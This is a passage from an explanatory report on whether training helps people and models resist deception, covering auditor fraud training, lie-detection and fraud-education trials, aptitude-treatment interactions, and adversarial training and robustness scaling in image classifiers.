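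However, the researchers chose the calls partly by measuring discomfort in the executives' voices. The measurements correctly indicated whether fraud had occurred at eight of the ten companies, with more discomfort at the fraudulent ones. The cue was therefore bound to help anyone who could hear or read it, and it may be less useful in unselected calls. Hobson and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with staged audit interviews, in which training did not improve the accuracy of senior accountants.

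### Lie-detection training

Far more studies have trained people to spot lies in general. A meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues found an average gain in overall accuracy of 0.33 standard deviations. Participants typically judged about 20 statements each, and with so few, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in their scores. The average gain would then be roughly four percentage points, such as from 54% to 58%.

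Of the 30 studies, 17 found a significant benefit and two found significant harm. The benefit depended most on what the trainers taught. Training in the content of statements, such as how much detail they contain and whether they hang together logically, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for training in body language and tone of voice and 0.19 for telling people whether each judgment was right. Liars differ only slightly from truth-tellers in how they move and sound, so there isn't much for a trainee to learn from those cues. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to a course on reading fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no course. Those who took the real course judged videos of liars and truth-tellers no better than the rest.

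Courses of 20 minutes or less also had no effect on average, while those of 21 to 60 minutes improved accuracy by 0.39 standard deviations and longer ones by 0.49. Lectures and videos without written instructions had no effect.

Training also improved the skill it targeted. Courses on signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths about the same. Courses on signs of truthfulness raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations and on lies by 0.25. This difference would matter to an audit firm, since the usual fraud course focuses on signs of fraud. But every course on signs of truthfulness also taught the content of statements, so the effect of teaching signs of truthfulness can't be separated from the effect of teaching content.

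Most of the studies trained students, who judged strangers in a laboratory. The effect was nearly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), which suggests that the published literature somewhat overstates the benefit of training. Only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately.

It may be enough to teach people which cue to trust. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged honest and deceptive statements. Those who relied on intuition did no better than chance, while those who judged only by how detailed the statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. Like Hobson and colleagues' auditors, they learned one good cue in a moment.

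Auditors don't necessarily use the best cues available to them. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors most often compare a company's figures against are worse at identifying fraud than others they use less often. *Auditing best practices*, a Journal of Accountancy summary of academic research, reports that auditors tend to see leaving out an expense as less deliberate than recording a false sale, although some employees are more likely to commit fraud by omission. Training that corrected these habits could improve sensitivity, but training that only told auditors to take their usual red flags more seriously would mostly make them more suspicious.

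### The cost of false alarms when fraud is rare

In most deception experiments about half the cases are deceptive, but fraud is rare in audits, which changes the value of a gain from training. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 audits involve fraud, that untrained auditors flag 50% of the frauds and 10% of the honest accounts, and that trained auditors flag 80% and 30%.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
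| Frauds flagged, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Honest accounts flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 294 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| Response criterion, *c* | 0.64 | −0.16 |

With training, auditors catch six more frauds but raise 196 more false alarms, so the share of their flags that are right falls from about one in 11 to one in 19. Their ability to tell fraud from honesty barely improves. Untrained auditors could have caught the same 80% of frauds just by lowering their threshold for suspicion, and they would then have flagged 33% of the honest accounts, compared with 30% for trained auditors.

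In a laboratory test where half the cases were fraudulent, the same training would raise the share of correct judgments from 70% to 75%. If 2% of cases were fraudulent, it would lower that share from 89% to 70%. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* makes the same point about machines meant to detect lies. It argues that where deception is rare, an evaluation that doesn't account for this makes the machines seem more accurate, and so more useful, than they are.

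By the same calculation, if Hobson and colleagues' auditors behaved as they did in the study in a population with 2% fraud, about 5% of their flags would be right with or without the instruction. The instruction would greatly increase both the frauds they caught and their false alarms, by almost the same proportion. In practice they would probably flag fewer companies, both fraudulent and honest, because the researchers had told them that half the companies were fraudulent, and a sensible auditor is less suspicious when she knows that fraud is rare.

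The training in the example could still be worthwhile. It produces about 33 more false alarms for each additional fraud caught, so it pays off if missing a fraud costs more than 33 times as much as investigating an honest account. That is quite plausible for a large fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* found a median loss of $1 million from financial statement fraud. If catching such a fraud prevented the whole loss, it would justify spending up to about $30,000 on each false alarm. But a firm could get nearly the same result without any training by telling its auditors to be more suspicious.

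### Why fraud examiners are a poor comparison group

Comparing fraud examiners, who have had fraud training, with ordinary auditors, who mostly haven't, doesn't isolate the effect of the training. People who choose to investigate fraud for a living may have been more suspicious, or more interested in how people cheat, before anyone trained them. Employers and certifying bodies then select among them. A certified fraud examiner has to pass an exam and have relevant work experience, so the certificate indicates ability and experience as well as training.

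Examiners also see different cases, since clients usually call them in after somebody has begun to suspect something. Suppose that half of an examiner's cases involve fraud, and that she flags 80% of the frauds and 30% of the honest cases, like the trained auditors in the example. Her flags are right 73% of the time. With the same habits in ordinary audits, where 2% of cases involve fraud, her flags would be right 5% of the time. Exposure to many frauds may have taught her to recognize them, as it presumably taught Johnson and colleagues' few successful partners, but it has also given her reason to expect them. Enget found that holders of fraud certificates over-audited, as one would expect from people used to suspicious cases.

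If fraud examiners do better than auditors on a test, training, selection and exposure could each be responsible. If they do no better, one of these may be offsetting the benefit of another. A firm can use Boritz and colleagues' comparison of specialists and auditors to decide whether to bring in a specialist, but not to judge whether a course would give its own auditors the same skills.

Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, avoided part of this problem by creating the difference in mindset himself. Auditors traditionally ask whether documents support a recorded transaction, while fraud specialists ask whether the transaction took place, because a culprit can produce a perfect set of documents. Chui put 85 accounting students into one of these mindsets before they worked on a case with high or low fraud risk. He concluded that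 the specialist mindset can improve assessments of fraud risk. Career choice and past cases can't explain the result, since none of the students were specialists. But the study tested only students, and assessing the risk of fraud is different from finding it.

Audit firms can use both training and specialists. *Assessing and responding to fraud risk* (2024), guidance from the US Center for Audit Quality, calls for training all auditors, including the less experienced, in their role in assessing and responding to fraud risk. It also suggests drawing on a firm's fraud experts in certain circumstances.

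### How frauds come to light

Outside the laboratory, auditors' judgment uncovers few frauds. The ACFE's 2026 study covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, investigated by certified examiners between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit uncovered 15% and management review 13%. External auditors uncovered 2%, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their financial statements.

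The 2% figure is weaker evidence against external auditors than it looks. External auditors look for misstatements large enough to mislead the readers of financial statements, but only 6% of the cases involved financial statement fraud, while 90% involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets. The median loss was $104,000, which is small relative to a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss more than three times as large. The study also includes only discovered frauds that examiners chose to submit, so it can't show how many frauds auditors miss.

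Auditors often face active deception. The culprits forged physical documents in 39% of the cases, created false electronic ones in 28%, and made no attempt at concealment in only 11%. An auditor who only checks that the paperwork is complete would miss a good forgery.

If tips matter this much, training ordinary employees to recognize and report fraud might achieve more than training auditors. The ACFE found a median loss of $84,000 at organizations that trained both staff and managers in fraud awareness, compared with $150,000 at those that trained neither. But 77% of organizations with at least 100 employees train their staff, compared with 25% of smaller ones, and the larger ones are also much more likely to have hotlines, internal auditors and other safeguards. Any of these safeguards could explain the smaller losses.

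In the ACFE's data, employees with fraud awareness training were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. The ACFE reports that they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of the employees who submitted these tips had been trained and 29% had not. But about 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so roughly 67% of the tips would have come from trained employees even if training made no difference.

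## Do more able people gain more from such training?

The experiments on auditors and lie detection mostly report average gains. An average gain of four percentage points in accuracy could mean that every trainee gained four points, or that half gained eight and the rest nothing. To learn whether ability explains such differences, researchers have to test people's ability, train some of them and not others, and compare the gains across ability levels. For resistance to deception, the best evidence of this kind comes from short lessons for the general public.

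### Aptitude-treatment interactions

The idea that a treatment's effect depends on a person's aptitude became prominent after Cronbach's 1957 address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Cronbach complained that experimenters looked for the treatment with the best average result and dismissed differences between people as error, while other psychologists studied those differences but ignored treatments. Neither group could work out which treatment suited which person.

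Cronbach proposed plotting payoff against aptitude for each treatment. If the line for one treatment is higher at every level of aptitude, everyone should get that treatment, and an aptitude test doesn't help assign people, however well it predicts their results. If the lines cross, people on opposite sides of the crossing point should get different treatments.

Cronbach's example of an interaction between ability and teaching method was an experiment by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna, who showed children a film and gave matched groups the soundtrack to read. Average comprehension was almost the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. Cronbach expected researchers to find many such interactions, though probably not with general intelligence, which predicts success under almost any kind of teaching. In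 1977 he and Richard Snow published a handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. A common summary of their work is that tightly structured teaching tends to suit less able students, while more able students may learn more from looser teaching.

The usual way to estimate an aptitude-treatment interaction is a regression:

Y = b0 + b1·A + b2·T + b3·A·T

Y is the outcome, such as the percentage of forged documents a person catches. A is ability, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. T is 1 for people who had the training and 0 for those who did not. An untrained person's expected score is b0 + b1·A, and training adds b2 + b3·A. So b2 is the gain for someone of average ability, and b3 is how much the gain changes with each standard deviation of ability. More able people gain more if b3 is positive and less if it is negative.

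Suppose an untrained person of average ability catches 50% of forgeries, each standard deviation of ability adds 5 points, and training adds 10 points for the average person.

| Forgeries caught | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Trained, b3 = 4 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| Trained, b3 = 0 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
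| Trained, b3 = −4 | 59% | 60% | 61% |

The average gain is 10 points in all three cases. With b3 at 4, training widens the gap between the less able and the more able person from 10 points to 18, and with b3 at −4 it shrinks the gap to 2. If b3 were as high as 12, training would leave the less able person worse off, at 43%.

If Y measures failure, such as money lost to scams, a negative b3 means that more able people gain more from the training. If everyone in a study had the training, the slope of Y against ability is b1 + b3, so a steep slope could mean that more able people gained more from the training or that they were already better before it started.

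### Why interactions are hard to detect

Studies need many more people to measure an interaction than to measure an average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the standard argument in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose a study trains half of N people, and half of each group has high ability. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of individual results. The interaction is a difference between two differences, calculated from four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

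The interaction is usually also smaller than the average effect. If training adds 15 points for one group and 25 for the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The interaction is then half the size of the average effect and has twice the standard error, so the study needs 16 times as many people to detect it equally reliably. With gains of 10 and 30 points it needs four times as many, and with gains of 0 and 40 it needs the same number.

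A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too high, because only overestimates are large enough to reach statistical significance. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. A study that finds no interaction between ability and training is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and if a small study does find one, the true interaction is probably smaller than the estimate.

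Researchers also sometimes infer an interaction because training had a significant effect in one group but not in another. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many interaction studies appear to succeed. If training improved scores by 6 points in one group and 4 in another, with a margin of error of 5 points for each, only the first gain would be significant, but the 2-point difference between the gains would not be.

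### Ability and training in general

More able people tend to have better results after job training. Colquitt, LePine and Noe (2000), in *Toward an Integrative Theory of Training Motivation*, pooled 20 years of research and found that cognitive ability was among the significant predictors of knowledge, skill and later use of what people had learned. But correlations between ability and results after a course can't separate the effect of ability itself (b1) from any extra benefit that more able people get from training (b3), so this finding is compatible with everyone gaining equally.

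Experiments that compare types of training come closer to answering this question. In *The impact of error training and individual differences on training outcomes*, Gully, Payne and colleagues (2002) taught 181 people a decision-making simulation, randomly assigning them to be encouraged to make errors, told to avoid errors, or given neither instruction. People with high cognitive ability benefited more from the encouragement than people with low ability, but the group told to avoid errors did better on average, by about half a standard deviation.

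*The moderating effect of individual differences in error-management training* reports a similar experiment, in which 164 people learned a simulated air traffic control task. More able trainees gained more from instructions that drew attention to errors, whether the instructions told people to make errors or avoid them. The researchers suggest that learning from one's errors takes mental capacity that less able trainees can't spare. That would matter for fraud training, since case studies of missed frauds teach through other people's errors.

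*Active/exploratory training promotes transfer* argues the opposite, that letting trainees explore for themselves can make up for low ability and motivation, while step-by-step guidance does little to help. If so, exploratory training should have a negative b3.

There is more research on prior knowledge, which is also part of capability. Teaching methods that help beginners can hold back people who already know the subject, a finding called the expertise reversal effect. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, strong guidance keeps beginners from overloading their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Knowledgeable learners don't need this help and may learn better with less of it.

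Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of this effect in 2025, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* gives the main results. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.51 standard deviations better with high support than with low support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.43 standard deviations worse. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

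These differences are large and run in opposite directions, but they come from comparing two types of teaching, so they don't measure how much each group gains over no teaching. Suppose beginners gain 10 points from a heavily guided course and 4 from a lightly guided one, while experts gain 8 and 12. This is an expertise reversal effect, yet experts gain more than beginners when each group takes the course that suits it (12 points against 10). If an audit firm gives everyone the same slow introduction to fraud, its specialists will probably gain least, but that may only be because the course was wrong for them.

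Even the pattern for guidance has exceptions. In *The Utility of the Interaction of Aptitude with Instructional Support in Training*, Whitener (1988) taught 118 people to prepare tax returns with high or low support. Everyone did better with high support, but more able people gained more from it. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.043), and with so few people its size is very uncertain.

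### A lesson on investment fraud

The most direct test of whether ability changes the gain from training against deception is a trial of fraud education. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, recruited 1,976 members of a representative panel of American adults. A third watched a three-minute video on five persuasion techniques that fraudsters use, such as promising enormous returns or creating urgency. Another third read a text version, and the rest had no lesson. Three months later, half of those who had a lesson received the other version as a reminder.

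Everyone then read investment pitches and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest. The researchers adapted the fraudulent pitches from real ones, including one for a program that promised at least 2% a day with no risk to the money invested. The honest pitch was a brokerage firm's description of an ordinary stock fund.

Immediately after the lesson, average interest in the frauds was 3.0 among people who had read the text and 3.2 among those who had watched the video, compared with 5.4 among people who had no lesson. Interest in the honest fund was also lower, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had almost disappeared. People who had also received the reminder still rated the frauds lower than the untrained group did (5.2 against 5.8) and were about as interested as that group in honest funds.

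Burke and colleagues had each person's scores on 45 test questions covering numeracy, vocabulary and verbal analogies. In their regression for the six-month results, the reminder lowered interest in the frauds by 0.55 points for someone of average ability, and by a further 0.37 points for each standard deviation of ability above average. The table applies these estimates to the untrained group's average.

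| Interest in fraudulent investments after six months (1 to 10) | One standard deviation below average ability | Average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Lesson and reminder | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Fall | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Ability alone gave no protection here. Among untrained people of similar age, education and income, the more able were slightly but not significantly more interested in the frauds. More financially literate people were significantly more interested, by about 0.3 points per standard deviation, perhaps because they are more willing to invest in anything. College graduates, however, rated the frauds about 0.3 points lower than others did.

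The trial therefore looks like a real case in which greater capability raised the payoff from training but did not protect people by itself. The results were similar for financial literacy, which the researchers measured with 14 questions on subjects such as compound interest. The reminder had a larger effect on how likely people with higher literacy thought they were to lose money, and probably also on their interest in investing.

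The summary in the trial's registration, *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke and Perez-Arce 2019), mentions comparing people by age group but not by ability or financial literacy. The researchers may have added those comparisons later, which would make the result more likely to be a fluke. However, Burke and colleagues estimated 18 interactions (two measures of ability, three kinds of lesson and three outcomes), and 10 were significant at the 5% level, all favoring abler or more literate people. Chance alone would produce about one. But the 18 tests overlap a good deal, so they amount to far fewer than 18 separate pieces of evidence.

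The study concludes that nearly all of the reminder's effect was among people in the top two-thirds of ability. Their interest in the frauds fell by 0.74 points, while the bottom third's fell by 0.20, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two groups, 0.53 points with a margin of error of about 0.55, narrowly misses significance. The difference in the reminder's effect is clearer for beliefs about the frauds. The reminder raised the abler group's estimate of the chance of losing money by 6.8 percentage points and barely changed the bottom third's.

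Results for the different formats are less certain. More able people gained more from the text and from the reminder, but Burke and colleagues found no such difference for the video alone. They suggest that more able people are better equipped to process text. But for interest in investing, the video estimate was in the same direction and about half the size, with a margin of error wide enough to include the reminder's estimate. Böhm's experiment is also evidence against their explanation, because ability mattered far more for the film than for the text.

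Reading the text once may even have harmed people in the bottom third of ability. Six months later, they put the chance of losing money on the frauds 5.9 points lower than untrained people of similar ability did. But they were not significantly more interested in investing, and with this many subgroups, the lower estimate may be due to chance.

The comparisons by ability cover only the six-month results, so they can't show whether more able people learned more from the lesson or just remembered it for longer. They also cover only the fraudulent pitches. On average, the reminder did not make people significantly warier of honest funds, but this effect may have differed between more and less able people. If so, some of the apparent gain among more able people could come from greater suspicion of all pitches rather than a better ability to spot fraud.

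### Tips for spotting false news

A trial in the United States and India seems at first to show a strong effect of education. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's published tips for spotting false news, such as being skeptical of shocking headlines. They gave the tips to a random half of each sample and asked everyone to rate the accuracy of actual headlines on a four-point scale.

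Discernment here means the gap between a person's average ratings of mainstream and false headlines. The tips widened this gap by 0.15 points in a sample matched to the US population and by 0.06 points in a highly educated online sample in India. They had no measurable effect in a random sample of voters from a mostly rural part of northern India.

| | United States, online | India, online | India, face to face |
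|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first survey | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| Answered all questions about the tips correctly | 66% | 28% | 24% |
| False headlines rated accurate, without the tips | 32% | 49% | 62% |
| False headlines rated accurate, with the tips | 24% | 44% | no significant change |
| Gain in discernment, points | 0.15 | 0.06 | not significant |

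The trial's direct comparison of its two Indian samples does not establish that the tips improved discernment more in the educated online sample than in the rural face-to-face one. The tips lowered belief in false headlines significantly more in the online sample. But they also lowered belief in mainstream headlines more in that sample, and the difference in discernment between the samples (0.057 points, standard error 0.039) was not significant.

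The three results also do not follow the order of education levels. The Indian online sample had more than twice the American sample's share of graduates but gained less than half as much discernment. The two countries' surveys used different tips and headlines, so this comparison is not a fair test of education either.

The Indian samples also differed in more than education. The online respondents were younger, more interested in politics and more often male. Nine in ten online respondents used WhatsApp, compared with 11% of the face-to-face respondents, most of whom had little experience of judging news online. Interviewers read the tips and headlines aloud to the face-to-face respondents, and had to leave out advice about cues such as web addresses. In an exploratory analysis, the tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both samples, which suggests that familiarity with online news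 might matter more than general ability. But the face-to-face sample included too few WhatsApp users for a precise estimate.

Similar shares of the two Indian samples, 28% and 24%, answered all the questions about the tips correctly, so understanding the tips doesn't explain the gap between those samples. It may help explain why the Americans gained more. In the US sample, the people who took in the tips were more likely to be college graduates and to know about politics. If this is common, more able people may gain more from any lesson partly because they are more likely to read it properly.

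The Americans also learned something different from the tips. Their belief fell most for headlines that untrained people already found implausible. In the Indian online sample, the fall in belief was almost unrelated to how plausible untrained people found a headline, which Guess and colleagues read as a sign that these respondents became more skeptical in general. The Indian respondents' belief in mainstream headlines also fell by over half as much as their belief in false ones, compared with less than a quarter as much in the United States. But *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that similar tips made American adults more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

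### Ceilings and motivation

Besides differences between samples, a ceiling effect can distort an interaction between ability and training, because able people who already resist most deception have little left to gain. A ceiling can't explain the results of the fraud trial, where untrained people of every ability level rated the frauds near the middle of the scale. It can't explain the rural Indian result either, since people who believed more of the false headlines had more room to improve.

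Ceiling effects are a more serious problem for studies of news headlines in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. It argues that people still fall for false news because they often lack the motivation to use the skills they have.

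Motivation could therefore produce an interaction even if a lesson taught nothing new. If a lesson mainly prompts people to stop and think, those who think well will benefit most. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, found that people told true claims from false ones much less well when deciding what to share than when asked directly about accuracy. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it) and on science knowledge were better at telling them apart. That is evidence about b1, the advantage careful thinkers already have. Estimating b3 would require comparing how much a prompt or lesson helps more and less reflective people.

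More able people might also try harder, particularly if the subject interests them. People who score well on financial literacy are more likely to invest, so they have more reason to pay attention to a lesson on investment fraud and to remember it. Part of the extra gain that seems to come from ability could therefore come from interest.

Workplace evidence suggests that ability does not greatly multiply the effect of effort. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that performance is the product of ability and motivation, so that each matters more when the other is high. The additive effects of the two accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance. Effort at work is not training, but this result is a reason to expect most interactions with ability to be modest.

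### How large the interaction might be

The fraud trial gives the most useful estimate. Judging by the margins of error in its regressions, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The reminder lowered interest in the frauds by about 0.24 standard deviations for a person of average ability, and each standard deviation of ability added about 0.16 to that reduction (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.27). Someone of high ability therefore probably gained more than someone of low ability, but the difference could range from slight to larger than the average effect.

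The true figure is probably toward the lower end. The researchers tested several interactions and highlighted the significant ones, which tends to exaggerate their size, and part of the effect may come from interest rather than ability. Ability also predicts gains less reliably outside this setting. More able people gained more in the two error-training experiments and in the tax course, but in the much larger literature on guidance, which group gains more depends on the teaching method.

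The interaction between ability and training may well be smaller among auditors than among the public. Auditors are nearly all graduates who have passed professional exams, so they differ less in ability. They also practice related skills every day, which may matter more than their remaining differences in ability.

An experiment would need about 1,200 people, half of them trained, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra gain of 0.16 standard deviations. If auditors' abilities varied half as much as the public's, it would need nearly 5,000. Even if they varied as much as the public's, Lloyd Bierstaker and colleagues' experiment, with 369 auditors, would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting that gain, and Hobson and colleagues' experiment, with 31, a chance of about 7%.

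## Why might a larger model learn a defense better?

More capable people may gain more from a lesson because they understand it better or find the subject more interesting. For neural networks, researchers have proposed the more basic explanation that a small network may lack the capacity to represent a robust solution. They developed this idea on image classifiers, where the attacks are simple enough to describe in a formula.

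### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a horse for a truck by changing the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's task as finding

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- *x* is an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label.
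- *θ* stands for the network's parameters.
- *δ* is the change the attacker makes to the image, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. A common rule lets each pixel move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.
- *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- *E* is the average over images.

The inner step, the maximum, is the attack. The attacker starts from a random point in *S*, works out which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. The outer step, the minimum, is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack then starts again against the new parameters. If the loss is small even for the worst *δ* in *S*, no allowed change will fool the network.

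In practice the attack may miss the worst allowed change *δ*, and then the network learns to resist only the changes the attack found. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with large allowed changes, the networks learned to withstand that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

### Room for a complicated boundary

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks to recognize handwritten digits, doubling the size each time. Even the small networks learned the task with ordinary training, but with strong adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read off the published chart that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, the score for always naming the same digit, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at 3 million.

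If each image is a point, a classifier is a boundary between the points with one label and those with another. Ordinary training only has to put each point on the correct side, and a straight line may do that. Adversarial training has to keep the whole of a small box around each point on the correct side, because the attacker can move the image anywhere in the box. The boundary then has to bend around the corners of the boxes, and a small network can't represent such a complicated shape.

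This is an extreme capability-training interaction. The same training was useless to the smallest networks and made the larger ones robust.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a much more general result. A model needs about *n* parameters to fit *n* data points, each described by *d* numbers, but about *n·d* parameters to fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't change the output much.

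They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. If a model's output is 1 at some point and its Lipschitz constant is 10, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.1 to bring the output down to 0. If the constant is 1, the attacker has to move it by at least 1, which is roughly the distance between data points in the simplest cases the theorem covers. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, the law is

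Lipschitz constant ≥ √(*nd*/*p*)

where *p* is the number of parameters. For 1,000 data points in 100 dimensions, it gives:

| Parameters | Lipschitz constant, at least about | Best safety margin it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The proof uses the fact that a smooth function in a space with many dimensions takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that a particular function with Lipschitz constant *L* fits all *n* labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can take roughly e^*p* meaningfully different forms, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*². Solving for *L* gives the law.

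The theorem has three assumptions. First, the data must be spread out in a way that makes smooth functions nearly constant. This property is called isoperimetry, and bell-curve data and points on a sphere have it. Second, the model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter can be astronomically large. Third, the labels must be partly random, and the model must fit them closely enough to memorize some of the randomness, so the theorem doesn't apply if training stops before that point.

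Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the requirement on how the data are spread, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers data points that depend on one another. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for a common type of two-layer network, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit is necessary for three-layer networks by constructing some with enormous parameters that violate the law.

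Even where it applies, the law shows only that a small model which memorizes noisy data must be steep somewhere, and the model could still be nearly flat around most inputs. The law also doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes a normally trained network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones, although it has about 36 million parameters and learned from only 50,000 images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early paper on adversarial training, pointed out that a deep network can represent a function that resists attack, but that training won't necessarily find it.

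Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to the digit-recognition results, a comparison they call highly speculative. The 60,000 training images have 784 pixels each, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, so Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150. With those values, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million, so the prediction is a few times too high, but closer than the 60,000 that the rule of one parameter per data point would give. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. The networks that people had trained to be robust on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion.

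### What happened in image recognition

Early results suggested that larger networks learn to resist attacks better. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained networks of different depths on ImageNet. With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points. With normal training, the same extra layers raised accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers. Depth also recovered some of the accuracy on ordinary images that adversarial training takes away. Adversarial training cut the 152-layer network's accuracy on these images from 79% to about 63%, and the 638-layer network regained six of those points.

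The normally trained network on RobustBench scores close to zero under strong attack. If normally trained networks of every size do the same, then nearly all of the advantage that larger networks have after adversarial training exists because they gained more from the training.

More computation increased this gain only slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, the strength of the training attack and other choices. The best accuracy under attack grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, using 100 times as much computation would raise a network's accuracy from 55% to less than 58%. Details of the setup mattered at least as much. Using what appeared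 to be the same recipe as an earlier paper, they got 59.9% instead of the 63.6% it reported, and they couldn't find out why.

Network size mattered more when the training data included a million synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their formula for the loss after adversarial training has one term that shrinks as the network grows, another that shrinks as the number of training images grows, and a constant that sets the minimum loss. A larger network therefore helps little when most of the loss comes from having too few images. By this formula, the 267-million-parameter network that held the CIFAR-10 record was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it scored 71.6%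 against the record holder's 70.7%. With more computation, they reached 73.7%.

They also estimated the limit of this improvement. The formula levels off at about 90%, and matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network used. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network and got many of them wrong too, which puts human accuracy on the whole test at about 90%. The attack had altered some images so much that they no longer showed the original object, or clearly showed a different one, so a network that gave the original label would have been wrong.

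The 73.7% network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44%. A variant of the first-place network had appeared to reach 75.3%, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.1%.

The robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's networks with normally trained ones. Where a normally trained network of exactly the same design was available, the CIFAR-10 networks that were robust under the usual pixel limit were on average 8 points less accurate on these images.

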